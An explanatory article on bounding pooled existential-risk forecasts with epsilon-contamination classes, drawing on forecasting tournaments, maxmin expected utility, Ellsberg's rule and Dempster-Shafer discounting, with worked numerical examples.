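# Epsilon-contamination neighborhoods around a pooled existential risk estimate

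## A pooled estimate of existential risk and the set of alternatives around it

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills off humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and an existential risk forecast is the probability that someone gives to such an event before a stated date. These forecasts can't be checked against a record of past human extinctions, so people usually ask many forecasters and pool their answers. The pooled estimate could easily be badly wrong. When statisticians mostly trust a distribution, they can give it most of the weight, give the small remainder, ε (epsilon), to some other distribution, and look at the whole range of results as that other distribution varies. The resulting set of distributions is called an epsilon-contamination neighborhood, or contamination class. Most of the dispute about using it for existential risk is over which other distributions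 to allow, and whether to plan for the worst of them or average over them.

Estimates vary a good deal with the definition of existential risk. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six, counting any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, even if people survive. Forecasting projects tend to ask more narrowly about extinction.

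### Three ways to combine forecasts

A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If forecasters 1 to n give probabilities p₁ … pₙ, and their weights w₁ … wₙ add up to 1, the pooled probability is w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ.

A geometric pool combines forecasters' odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. To calculate the pool, one raises each forecaster's odds to the power of that forecaster's weight, multiplies the results, and converts the product o back into a probability with o/(1 + o). A median pool takes the middle forecast.

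The choice of pooling rule hardly matters when forecasters roughly agree, but their estimates of existential risk can differ by factors of hundreds. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project with 22 people in which the worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The first row below pools one forecaster from each group with a third at 1%, giving all three equal weight. The other rows change one forecast at a time.

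| Forecasts | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 25% | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 99% | 33.4% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 25% | 8.7% | 0.15% | 1% |

The linear pool depends mostly on the highest forecast, and it barely changes when a sceptic's forecast falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The geometric pool is sensitive to both very high and very low forecasts, but it breaks down at the limits, where a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the whole pool zero, however small its weight. The median does not change when extreme forecasts become more extreme, which protects it against an outlier but also means it can fail to reflect a minority who are sure of catastrophe.

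Some forecasting teams also "extremize" the pooled figure, pushing it further towards 0 or 1, on the theory that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence and is therefore too timid. The Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers that won a US government forecasting competition, did this with its members' combined forecasts, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. One method is to raise the pooled odds to a power above 1. With a power of 2, for illustration, a pooled estimate of 1% becomes about 0.01%. Extremizing may be sensible for elections, but a correction developed for short-run questions is weak grounds for cutting an extinction risk a hundredfold.

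So any pooled estimate p0 already contains a decision about how much the dissenters count.

### The 2022 tournament

The main source for a pooled estimate of extinction risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its forecasts are now dated because they predate ChatGPT, as the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out when the results appeared.

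The institute recruited specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, along with "superforecasters". The Good Judgment Project used that name for the top 2% of its volunteers in a given year, but it now covers people with strong records on short-run questions generally. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of specialists or only of superforecasters, and then argued in mixed groups before forecasting again. There were 59 questions, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the project.

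It is hard to pay people for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive written arguments, and for questions that run past 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", in which a participant earns more by correctly guessing what the other experts and superforecasters will say. According to a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the weakness of this method is that superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and talk to each other a lot.

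Hadshar's post and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* seem to have swapped the numbers of superforecasters and experts among the 169 participants. Both give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the institute's full report counts 80 experts (32 on AI, 15 generalists on long-run risk, 12 on biology, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate), which leaves 89 superforecasters. Hadshar's tables also list 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which is impossible if there were only 80.

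The organisers counted it as extinction if the human population fell below 5,000, and as a catastrophe if more than 10% of people died within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives these medians for the period to 2100:

| | Extinction | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 9% |
| Experts | 6% | 20% |

Four months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were careful Bayesians weighing the same evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants were people of ordinary rationality who looked for confirmation and had little fear of being proved wrong soon. Lack of time may not explain the disagreement, since participants in Karger's later project with the 22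 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still did not converge much.

There are other reasons to treat the figures with caution. About 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which existential risk is a central concern, so the expert pool probably over-represents people who were already worried. The format of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee, commenting under the announcement in a personal capacity, thought that tournament participants were less prone to this effect. That is plausible, but a weaker effect could still be large, given that the public's answers differed by a factor of about a million. Karger says that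 nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

The pool still has some value, because the median of all participants was more accurate than the typical individual on the questions that have since resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But the problems above make it hard to treat 1%, or 6%, as the single correct probability.

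### Newer figures

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a group of 339 experts who forecast AI's progress and effects every month. The panel's main advantage over the tournament is that it can repeat questions, which shows how a pooled figure changes over time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports the first repeat of a question, which panelists had originally answered in the summer of 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also from the institute, presents the next wave, in which panelists estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, both from any source and from AI directly. These estimates use the tournament's definition of "catastrophe", so they cannot stand in for an extinction figure.

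The other recent source is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues. About 10% responded, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. Asked how likely it is that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, they gave a median answer of 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean, which is a linear pool with equal weights, was 18.3%, so using it instead of the median nearly doubles the estimate.

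The 1%, 6% and 10% figures do not all measure the same quantity. Compared with the tournament, the survey covers a single cause and a wider outcome, and its question, as Portfolio reports it, has no deadline. Its respondents also came from a narrower field and did not spend months debating each other. Still, the newer figure is well above the tournament's, so 1% is a low starting point today.

### The contamination class

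Suppose someone adopts a pooled forecast anyway, because a decision is due and there is nothing better. The statistician James Berger argued in the 1980s that nobody can write down a prior distribution without error, least of all in finite time. The natural response is to do one's best and then check how much the answer changes nearby. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, review several definitions of "nearby". The one at issue here comes from Berger and Berliner (1986):

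Γ = { π = (1 − ε)π0 + εq : q ∈ Q }

- π0 is the pooled distribution. For a yes-or-no event it comes down to one number, p0, but it can also be a full distribution, for instance over how many people die.
- ε is a number between 0 and 1, the weight that one withdraws from π0. Watson and Holmes call it the perceived contamination error.
- q, the contaminant, is an alternative distribution over the same outcomes, and it receives the weight ε.
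- Q, the contaminating class, is the set of alternatives that one is willing to consider.
- π is one resulting mixture, and Γ (capital gamma) is the set of all of them.

Each π in Γ is itself a linear pool that gives weight 1 − ε to the original forecast and weight ε to another distribution. Unlike ordinary pooling, Γ leaves that other distribution unspecified.

The range for a yes-or-no event follows in a few lines. Let A be the catastrophe. Any member of the class gives it the probability

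π(A) = (1 − ε)p0 + ε·q(A).

The first term is the same for every member, so only q(A) can vary. In the unrestricted class, where Q contains every distribution, q(A) can be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lower probability, (1 − ε)p0, and setting it to 1 gives the upper probability, (1 − ε)p0 + ε.

If p0 is 1%, the superforecasters' median, and ε is 5%, the lower probability is 0.95 × 1% = 0.95% and the upper probability is 0.95% + 5% = 5.95%.

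The range is exactly ε wide whatever the pooled estimate is, and for a rare event it is very lopsided around that estimate. Here the probability can fall by a twentieth of a percentage point and rise by almost five. For an unrestricted class around a small risk, the upper end depends mostly on ε and only weakly on the pooled estimate. If the pooled estimate dropped tenfold, to 0.1%, the upper probability would only fall from 5.95% to 5.095%.

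### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Ordinary expected utility theory requires a single probability distribution. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the products, then picks the option with the highest total. A contamination class contains many distributions, and the options may rank differently under different ones.

An urn example associated with the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows what people often do in that position. Two urns hold 100 balls each, and every ball is red or blue. Urn A has 50 of each colour, while the mix in urn B is unknown. A player wins $100 for drawing a ball of a chosen colour, and many people would rather draw from A, whichever colour it is. No single probability of drawing red from B explains this, because preferring A for red implies that the probability is below one half, while preferring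 A for blue implies that it is above one half. This dislike of unknown odds, beyond any dislike of risk, is called ambiguity aversion.

Gilboa and Schmeidler set out a decision rule called maxmin expected utility in a 1989 paper. Under this rule, one computes each option's expected utility under every distribution in a set C and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. For example, suppose that utility equals money and that urn B is a contaminated fifty-fifty urn with ε = 5% and unrestricted Q. The chance of drawing red from B ranges from 0.95 × 50% = 47.5% to 52.5%, and so does the chance of drawing blue. A bet that pays $100 if a given colour is drawn therefore has a lowest expected value of $47.50 with B, against $50 with A, so one chooses A whether the bet is on red or blue.

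The paper's main result is a representation theorem. If a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, they behave as if they were applying maxmin to some closed and convex set of distributions, and the converse holds too. Most of the axioms are standard. Two carry the weight:

- *Uncertainty aversion*: if someone is indifferent between two options, they like a mixture of the two at least as much as either one. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, and someone who dislikes ambiguity should welcome that.
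- *Certainty-independence*: mixing two options with the same sure thing, in the same proportion, never reverses their ranking. Expected utility theory demands this for mixtures with anything at all. Gilboa and Schmeidler ask for it only when the third ingredient is constant, because a constant cannot hedge anything.

The theorem supports the form of the rule but does not determine which set a person ought to have. In the theorem, C is derived from someone's preferences, whereas with a contamination class the analyst builds the set first and derives the choice from it. This leaves the meaning of ε unsettled. One can treat it as a judgement about how likely the pool is to be wrong. But Watson and Holmes remark that one can also see the set in maxmin as describing aversion to uncertainty, in which case a larger ε partly reflects more caution. Two people with the same opinion of the tournament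 could then pick different values of ε without either making a mistake.

Maxmin expected utility is also easy to confuse with worst-case reasoning, which the statistician Abraham Wald axiomatized in 1950. Worst-case reasoning ignores probabilities and compares each option's worst possible outcome. Someone using it to choose between a certain $10 and the $100 bet on urn A, where the odds are known to be even, would take the $10 because the bet could pay nothing. Someone using maxmin would take the bet, which is worth $50 on the only distribution in the set. They would also choose the bet on urn B over the $10, since maxmin values that bet at $47.50. Watson and Holmes object that Wald's rule is extremely pessimistic in every situation, whatever the evidence. That objection applies to maxmin only to the extent that the set of distributions is large. With ε = 0, maxmin over the contamination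 class is ordinary expected utility. With ε = 1 and no limit on Q, it is Wald's rule. For values of ε in between, maxmin over the unrestricted class is a weighted average of the option's pooled expected utility and the utility of its worst outcome.

### The two open choices

The formula fixes neither ε nor Q. Q usually matters more, at least when the pooled risk is small, but ε gets most of the attention because it is a single number and looks measurable.

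In the first case, p0 remains at 1% and the highest probability in Q is the tournament experts' median of 6%. With ε = 5%, the upper probability is 0.95% + 0.3% = 1.25%. Doubling ε to 10% reduces the pool's weight from 95% to 90% and gives an upper probability of 0.9% + 0.6% = 1.5%, an increase of only 0.25 percentage points.

If the set of alternatives also includes one forecaster at 99%, the upper probability at ε = 5% jumps to 0.95% + 4.95% = 5.9%, almost as high as in the unrestricted class. Doubling ε to 10% then raises it to 10.8%. Adding that forecaster raises the upper probability far more than doubling ε did before, and it also makes the choice of ε matter.

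Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, according to the summary in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. An unrestricted class Q of alternatives includes a forecast of certain doom whether or not anybody holds it. With a narrower class, the analyst must decide whether to include Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. Watson and Holmes note that statisticians usually do restrict Q so that it is not "too big".

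For a decision, a contaminant also has to specify how the risk changes with what people do. The book's claim is conditional on the systems being built, so on that forecast not building them would remove most of the danger. Someone else might put the risk at 99% whatever anyone does. Both forecasts add the same 4.95 points to the upper probability, but a programme that stops the building looks enormously valuable on the first and achieves nothing on the second.

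## Treating the remaining ε as complete ignorance

The simplest option is to include every possible forecast in Q. The forecasters have already used whatever base rates, theories and expert opinions they could find, so if their pooled estimate is badly wrong, that material was misleading. Someone who then insists that the true risk can't be above 6% is probably relying on the same material again. It seems more honest to admit complete ignorance about the risk in this case, which has weight ε.

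*An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) describes a person who is (1 − ε) × 100% certain of one distribution but fears that, with chance ε, her conviction is completely wrong and she knows nothing about the true distribution.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a courtroom example that supports the same view. A witness who is 80% reliable accuses a defendant. Her testimony gives 80% support to his guilt, but the other 20% supports neither guilt nor innocence, because an unreliable witness can still be right. If a pool of forecasters resembles that witness, the chance that the pool is unreliable is no reason to expect a higher risk, a lower one, or any particular alternative.

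### A cap on losses, then a weight on the worst case

The idea of trusting a guess while guarding against its being wrong is older than the contamination class. Wald's worst-case rule picks the procedure with the lowest maximum risk, where "risk" means expected loss. *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1952) proposes a looser rule. The statistician considers every procedure whose maximum risk exceeds Wald's minimum by no more than a set amount, then chooses the one with the lowest average risk under a prior guessed from past experience.

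Suppose the pooled probability of some disaster is 1%, and a planner can choose between three levels of preparation. The losses in this example are invented.

| Preparation | Loss without the disaster | Loss with the disaster | Average loss at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Modest | 2 | 60 | 2.58 |
| Full | 10 | 20 | 10.1 |

Under Wald's rule, the planner prepares fully, because the maximum loss is then only 20. If the planner will accept a maximum 40 units higher, the cap is 60. Doing nothing would exceed that cap, and modest preparation has a lower average loss than full preparation, so the planner prepares modestly. If the planner will accept a maximum 80 units above 20, every option is within the cap, and the planner does nothing because that has the lowest average loss. The pooled estimate only determines the ranking of options within the cap, and the cap doesn't depend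 on how likely the disaster is.

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, published in 1961, builds on Hodges and Lehmann but replaces the cap with a weight. He scores each option as

ρ × (expected payoff on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (minimum expected payoff)

and picks the highest score. The number ρ (rho) is the person's confidence in the best estimate, so 1 − ρ does the job of ε. Ellsberg meant the rule for situations in which information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and he counted wide disagreement between people as one of the signs. Forecasts of extinction that range from 0.1% to 25% certainly qualify.

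But Ellsberg takes the minimum only over distributions that the person still finds "reasonable" after considering the evidence, so his rule restricts Q. This restriction matters in his best-known example, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in an unknown mix. A winning bet is worth 6 units of utility and a losing bet is worth 0. Most people would rather bet on red than on yellow, and on "yellow or black" than on "red or black". The table uses Ellsberg's illustrative ρ of 1/4, and its last column gives the score if the minimum is taken over all distributions instead.

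| Bet | Best estimate | Reasonable minimum | Ellsberg's score | Score with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Yellow | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red or black | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Yellow or black | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Ellsberg's scores reproduce the usual preferences. But if the set of distributions has no limits, then for every bet it includes one on which the player is certain to lose, so every minimum is zero and the preferences disappear. The player would be ignoring the one known fact about the urn, that a third of the balls are red.

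A defender of the unrestricted class can recover Ellsberg's scores by contaminating only the player's beliefs about the mix of yellow and black balls and keeping the number of red balls fixed at 30. The earlier two-urn example similarly contaminated urn B but not urn A. So "unrestricted" always means unrestricted over some list of possibilities, which someone has to choose. That list is easy to write for an urn, but for extinction it is much less clear which facts we could still rely on if the pooled estimate failed.

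Ellsberg expected his rule to be conservative in the everyday sense of favouring familiar courses of action, because people usually know the odds of familiar actions better than those of new ones. That may not hold for existential risk, where forecasters also disagree about the consequences of carrying on as before.

*Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (Epstein and Patel, 2024) credits the statistician Peter Huber with proposing the contamination formula in 1964. Huber wanted to estimate the centre of a set of measurements, most of which follow a bell curve, while a fraction ε contains gross errors from an unknown distribution. A few extreme errors can shift the average a long way, so he looked for an estimator that limits their effect. The best one lies between the mean and the median, and it moves from the mean towards the median as ε rises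 from 0 to 1.

Huber's ε is the share of bad measurements among many, and bad measurements often show up as outliers. A pooled forecast of extinction is a single forecast about an event that can happen at most once. One can still use Huber's formula for it, but ε then has to mean how far to distrust the forecast.

### The Nishimura-Ozaki theorem

Written out for an option f, the weighted average that maxmin uses over the unrestricted class is

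V(f) = (1 − ε) × (expected utility of f under π0) + ε × (utility of f's worst outcome).

The second term appears because an unrestricted contaminant can put all its weight on whichever state of the world is worst for f. In the planner's example with ε = 5%, the losses come to:

- no preparation: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95
- modest preparation: 0.95 × 2.58 + 0.05 × 60 = 5.45
- full preparation: 0.95 × 10.1 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.6

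The planner therefore chooses modest preparation, but would do nothing if ε were below about 3.8% and would prepare fully if it were above about 15.8%. Any option that is best under the formula also has the lowest average loss among options whose worst outcome is no worse than its own, so it would also be best under Hodges and Lehmann's rule if the cap were set at that worst outcome.

Nishimura and Ozaki prove which preferences the formula describes. They start with five axioms from the economist David Schmeidler, which require, among other things, a consistent ranking of options and a weakened form of the independence that expected utility theory demands. These axioms alone allow a person to weight events with numbers that don't add up to 1. Nishimura and Ozaki add two more:

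- *Dominance of the best-and-worst gamble.* Take any option and construct a gamble that pays the option's best outcome with probability 1 − ε and its worst with probability ε. The person never prefers the option to this gamble. Even on the most favourable view of an option, then, its worst outcome keeps a weight of ε.
- *Irrelevance of the worst outcome to everything else.* Remove the ε share that belongs to the worst outcome, and the rest of the option's value must behave as in ordinary expected utility theory. If the person mixes two options, the remainders mix in the same proportion. If one option is at least as good as another in every state, its remainder is at least as good too.

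Modest preparation illustrates the second axiom. Its total loss is 5.45, of which the worst outcome contributes 0.05 × 60 = 3. Dividing the remaining 2.45 by 0.95 gives 2.58, the average loss under the pool.

By the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all seven axioms if and only if the person acts as if applying the formula with a single distribution π0. But ε appears in both of the new axioms, so one person can satisfy them with ε = 5% and another with ε = 20%. Both are consistent, and the theorem is no reason for either to change their ε.

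What it does offer is a way to measure ε from someone's choices. With ε = 5%, the $100 bets on red and on blue from urn B were worth $47.50 each. Holding both bets guarantees $100, yet their separate values add up to only $95, and the missing 5% is ε. Someone who values each bet at $40 has an ε of 20%. This is a fact about the person, and it can't show that 20% is too cautious or 5% too rash. (With extinction, of course, nobody could collect on the bet, so one would have to infer ε from other choices.)

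The axioms also require the same proportional shortfall for every uncertain event the distribution covers. If π0 covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, the same ε must apply to all three. Yet someone might reasonably trust the forecasters more about nuclear war, where there are decades of crises to study, than about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Nishimura and Ozaki mention that economists have used contamination in models of search, portfolio choice, learning and voting, partly because it is easy to handle mathematically. Much of that ease comes from using a single ε.

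### Discounting an unreliable source

Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for reasoning from incomplete evidence, also leads to the same class. It lets an analyst give weight to a set of outcomes without dividing the weight among them. The *belief* in an event is the total weight that definitely supports it. Its *plausibility* is one minus the total weight that definitely supports the opposite.

Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. One visible side has a star, two visible sides are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have one too. In the contamination model, p0 = 1/3 is the probability based on the visible sides alone, and ε = 1/2 is the fraction of sides that are hidden. The lower probability is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the upper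 probability is 1/6 + 1/2 = 4/6.

To discount a source, the analyst multiplies its weights by its reliability and assigns the rest to ignorance, that is, to the set of all outcomes together. Suppose that the source gives a catastrophe probability p0 and has reliability 1 − ε. Then

belief = (1 − ε)p0

plausibility = 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − p0) = (1 − ε)p0 + ε.

These are exactly the lower and upper probabilities of the unrestricted class. The match extends to full distributions. If a distribution π gives every event at least its discounted belief, (1 − ε)π0, then [π − (1 − ε)π0]/ε is never negative and has total 1. It is therefore a legitimate contaminant, so π belongs to the class.

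Lohn applies this to an imaginary expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and whom an analyst considers 30% reliable:

- support for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045
- support for no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255
- ignorance: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

This is contamination with p0 = 15% and ε = 0.7, and the probability ranges from 4.5% to 74.5%. The figures are only illustrative, but the range depends heavily on reliability. A pooled estimate of 1% with ε = 5% is equivalent to a 1% estimate from a source that is 95% reliable, and its plausibility is 5.95%. At 30% reliability, the plausibility would be 70.3%. Lohn recognises that a high degree of ignorance can produce alarming plausibilities, and thinks they might motivate stronger policy.

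A disagreement about probability can also reflect different levels of ignorance. Lohn points out that the worried and sceptical groups in Karger's project, whose forecasts differed by a factor of 250, could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics were 50% ignorant and the worried group 99.8% ignorant. The gap would then come from how much evidence each group saw *against* catastrophe. Lohn doubts that this explains the gap between these two groups, because their arguments suggest that they did differ about the evidence for catastrophe.

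### Where belief and plausibility stop being bounds

Lohn warns against always treating belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on probability. They are such bounds for a single discounted source, as the arithmetic above shows, but treating them that way becomes a problem when analysts combine conflicting sources.

Lohn adds a second expert, who says 20% and is also 30% reliable, which gives weights of 0.06, 0.24 and 0.7. Dempster's rule, the standard method for independent sources, multiplies the two experts' weights together, drops the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. The combined weights are 0.078 for catastrophe, 0.419 against and 0.503 for ignorance, so the probability seems to lie between 7.8% and 58%.

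We can check this by combining probabilities directly. The first expert's class runs from 4.5% to 74.5% and the second's from 6% to 76%. Combining one probability from each range by the same multiplication gives results from 0.3%, if both are at the bottom, to 90%, if both are at the top. The belief of 7.8% is far above 0.3%, so it isn't a lower bound on what the two classes jointly allow.

People read belief functions in two ways, as limits on a set of probabilities or as a measure of evidence. Smets, who developed a version of the theory that does not rest on probabilities, says that Shafer's 1976 book modelled belief without probability theory, and that Shafer's later talk of upper and lower probabilities caused confusion. Contamination fits the first reading, so an analyst can safely borrow the discounting step but should be careful about borrowing Dempster's rule with it.

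The size of ε also depends heavily on whether the experts are independent. Under Dempster's rule, ten experts who each say 15%, each with 30% reliability, would reduce ignorance from 70% to about 4%. That could be right if they had ten separate bodies of evidence. If they had all read the same articles, Lohn would instead use a form of geometric pooling, which leaves ignorance at 70% in the two-expert example. Participants in the 2022 tournament spent months reading each other's arguments, so treating them as independent would make ε far too small.

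Lohn acknowledges other weaknesses in the method. Different combination rules can give different and sometimes paradoxical answers, which he calls an important shortcoming. Asking experts for belief and plausibility is still an attempt to quantify the unknowable, and experts have had more practice with probabilities than with these measures. However, it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. Lohn mainly hopes the method will make communication about risk clearer, whether or not it makes the numbers more accurate.

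Another, more technical objection comes from Pearl, who finds in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that belief-function theory has trouble with incomplete knowledge in the form of conditional sentences, and that the usual ways of encoding if-then rules lead to counterintuitive conclusions. Many claims about existential risk are conditional, including Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about superhuman AI.

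### Distributions that nobody holds

An obvious objection to the unrestricted class is that it contains forecasts no one would defend. For a forecast made in 2022, for example, it includes a distribution that makes human extinction in 2023 certain. It also allows a different worst case for each option. If a safety programme might backfire, the formula gives weight ε to the programme backfiring when one considers funding it, and weight ε to disaster without the programme when one considers refusing, though hardly anyone would hold both forecasts at once.

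Ellsberg answers that the extra weight does not represent an opinion. His cautious decision-maker "does not actually expect the worst", but acts as though it were somewhat more likely than the best estimate implies. Ellsberg accepts that the resulting weights change with the payoffs, so they can't be anyone's probabilities. For someone who uses the class this way, a contaminant that has no supporters is not a defect. Defenders can add that ε is meant to cover the case in which nobody in the discussion is roughly right, and that limiting Q to forecasts people hold rules that case out.

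Ellsberg also imagines a critic who objects that this counts bad outcomes twice, since the best estimate already includes them. The critic has a point about existential risk, because the pool already includes pessimists' forecasts. Ellsberg's decision-maker replies that he knows how little evidence the estimate rests on, and that he would back it "if we were betting with pennies". On this view, confidence in an estimate is a separate judgement from the estimate itself, and it matters more when the stakes are high.

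I think both replies succeed against the complaint that nobody believes these distributions.

They are less persuasive against the complaint that people would still know something. Ellsberg dismissed complete ignorance as unrealistic, although he thought considerable ignorance was common. Even if the tournament's AI forecasts turned out to be badly wrong, people would still know roughly how many nuclear warheads exist, just as the player still knows that a third of the balls are red.

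Giving up such knowledge weakens the conclusions an analyst can draw. Epstein and Patel study how to infer people's decision rules from their choices when the analyst doesn't know which options each person had. If the analyst assumes nothing about those options, almost any pattern of choices fits some explanation, so the data rule out very little. They therefore let the analyst use any partial information available. An extinction forecaster could similarly limit the shape or quantiles of the alternatives, but would need grounds for those limits that hold even if the pooled estimate is wrong.

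## Limiting the alternatives by shape, by quantiles or by another kind of mixture

An analyst who wants to keep absurd forecasts out of Q can borrow from Bayesian statistics, where the same problem came up in the 1980s. A Bayesian combines a prior distribution for an unknown quantity with data to get a posterior distribution. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied how far the posterior can move as the prior ranges over a contamination class. They tried three versions of Q: all distributions, only symmetric distributions with a single peak, and only contaminants that leave the whole mixture with a single peak. Statisticians call a single-peaked distribution unimodal and its peak's location the mode.

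The case for such limits depends on what the class is for. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, contrasts a "class of reasonable priors" with a "reasonable class of priors". Every member of the first must be an opinion that a sensible person could hold on the available information. For the second, only the upper and lower probabilities of the whole set matter, so individual members can be arbitrarily strange. Ellsberg's cautious decision-maker can accept strange members, but robust Bayesians generally want every member to be reasonable, so that a distribution nobody could believe never determines the answer.

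In ordinary statistical problems, these limits narrow the range of answers a lot. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors*, considers a child who scores 115 on an intelligence test. The test's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and true scores in the population average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. If ε = 10% and only mixtures whose peak and median are both 100 are allowed, the probability that the child's true score is above 100 lies between 0.89 and 0.91. With an unrestricted Q, the range would be about 0.82 to 0.92. But much of the narrowness of both ranges comes from the test score, and extinction forecasters have no comparable data.

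### A single peak, but on which scale?

Shape limits have no effect on a yes-or-no event, because a single probability has no shape. Requiring survival to be the more likely outcome would cap q(A) at 50%, but that limits the probability itself.

Shape starts to matter when the unknown quantity is continuous. Suppose the annual hazard h, the probability of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before, is the same every year. A hazard of 0.0001 gives a risk of about 0.8% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, which is close to the pooled 1%. Opinions about h differ by large factors, so we work with log10 h, which can't exceed 0 because h can't exceed 1. Let the pooled distribution be a bell curve in log10 h with its peak at −4 (h = 0.0001) and a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean hazard is then about 0.00013, and the risk by 2100 is about 1%.

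The probability of catastrophe next year is the mean of h, so the worst contaminant is the one with the highest mean. Without limits, it puts all its weight on h = 1. Now suppose that each contaminant must have a single peak at −4. Its density can't rise as one moves away from −4, so the most it can do is stay flat all the way from −4 to 0. The mean hazard of that uniform distribution is

(1/4) × ∫ 10^x dx, from x = −4 to x = 0, which is (1 − 0.0001)/(4 ln 10) ≈ 0.11.

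*Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) also covers contaminants that are both unimodal and symmetric. In the hazard example, symmetry forces the flat stretch to run from −8 to 0, which halves the mean to 0.054.

The same requirement causes trouble when it is stated for h instead of its logarithm, because a single peak at h = 0.0001 allows a uniform distribution from 0.0001 to 1, whose mean is about 0.50. The last two columns of the table give the upper probability of catastrophe with ε = 5%.

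| Contaminants allowed | Worst contaminant | Its mean hazard | Next year | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | h = 1 for certain | 1 | 5.0% | 5.95% |
| One peak, scale of h | Uniform in h, 0.0001 to 1 | 0.50 | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| One peak, scale of log10 h | Uniform in log10 h, −4 to 0 | 0.11 | 0.55% | 3.6% |
| One symmetric peak, scale of log10 h | Uniform in log10 h, −8 to 0 | 0.054 | 0.28% | 2.3% |

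The effect of requiring one peak at one in ten thousand depends on whether the annual hazard h is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale. The upper probability for next year is almost five times higher on the linear scale, because the distribution that is uniform in h puts 90% of its weight on annual hazards above 10%, while the one that is uniform in log10 h puts 25% there.

Requiring a single peak on the log scale cuts the upper probability for next year by a factor of nine, but the one for 2100 by only about 40%. Over 78 years, an annual hazard of 5% gives nearly the same probability of catastrophe as a hazard of 100%, so ruling out contaminants concentrated at 100% doesn't help much.

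Berger and Berliner's third class is slightly looser, because only the mixture has to be unimodal. Sivaganesan proves that the most extreme priors in this class equal (1 − ε)π0 except on one or two intervals, where they are flat. In the hazard example, the worst contaminant can put no mass around −4, where the pool already has a peak, and make the mixture flat from about −3.1 to 0. The contaminant's mean is then 0.14 instead of 0.11.

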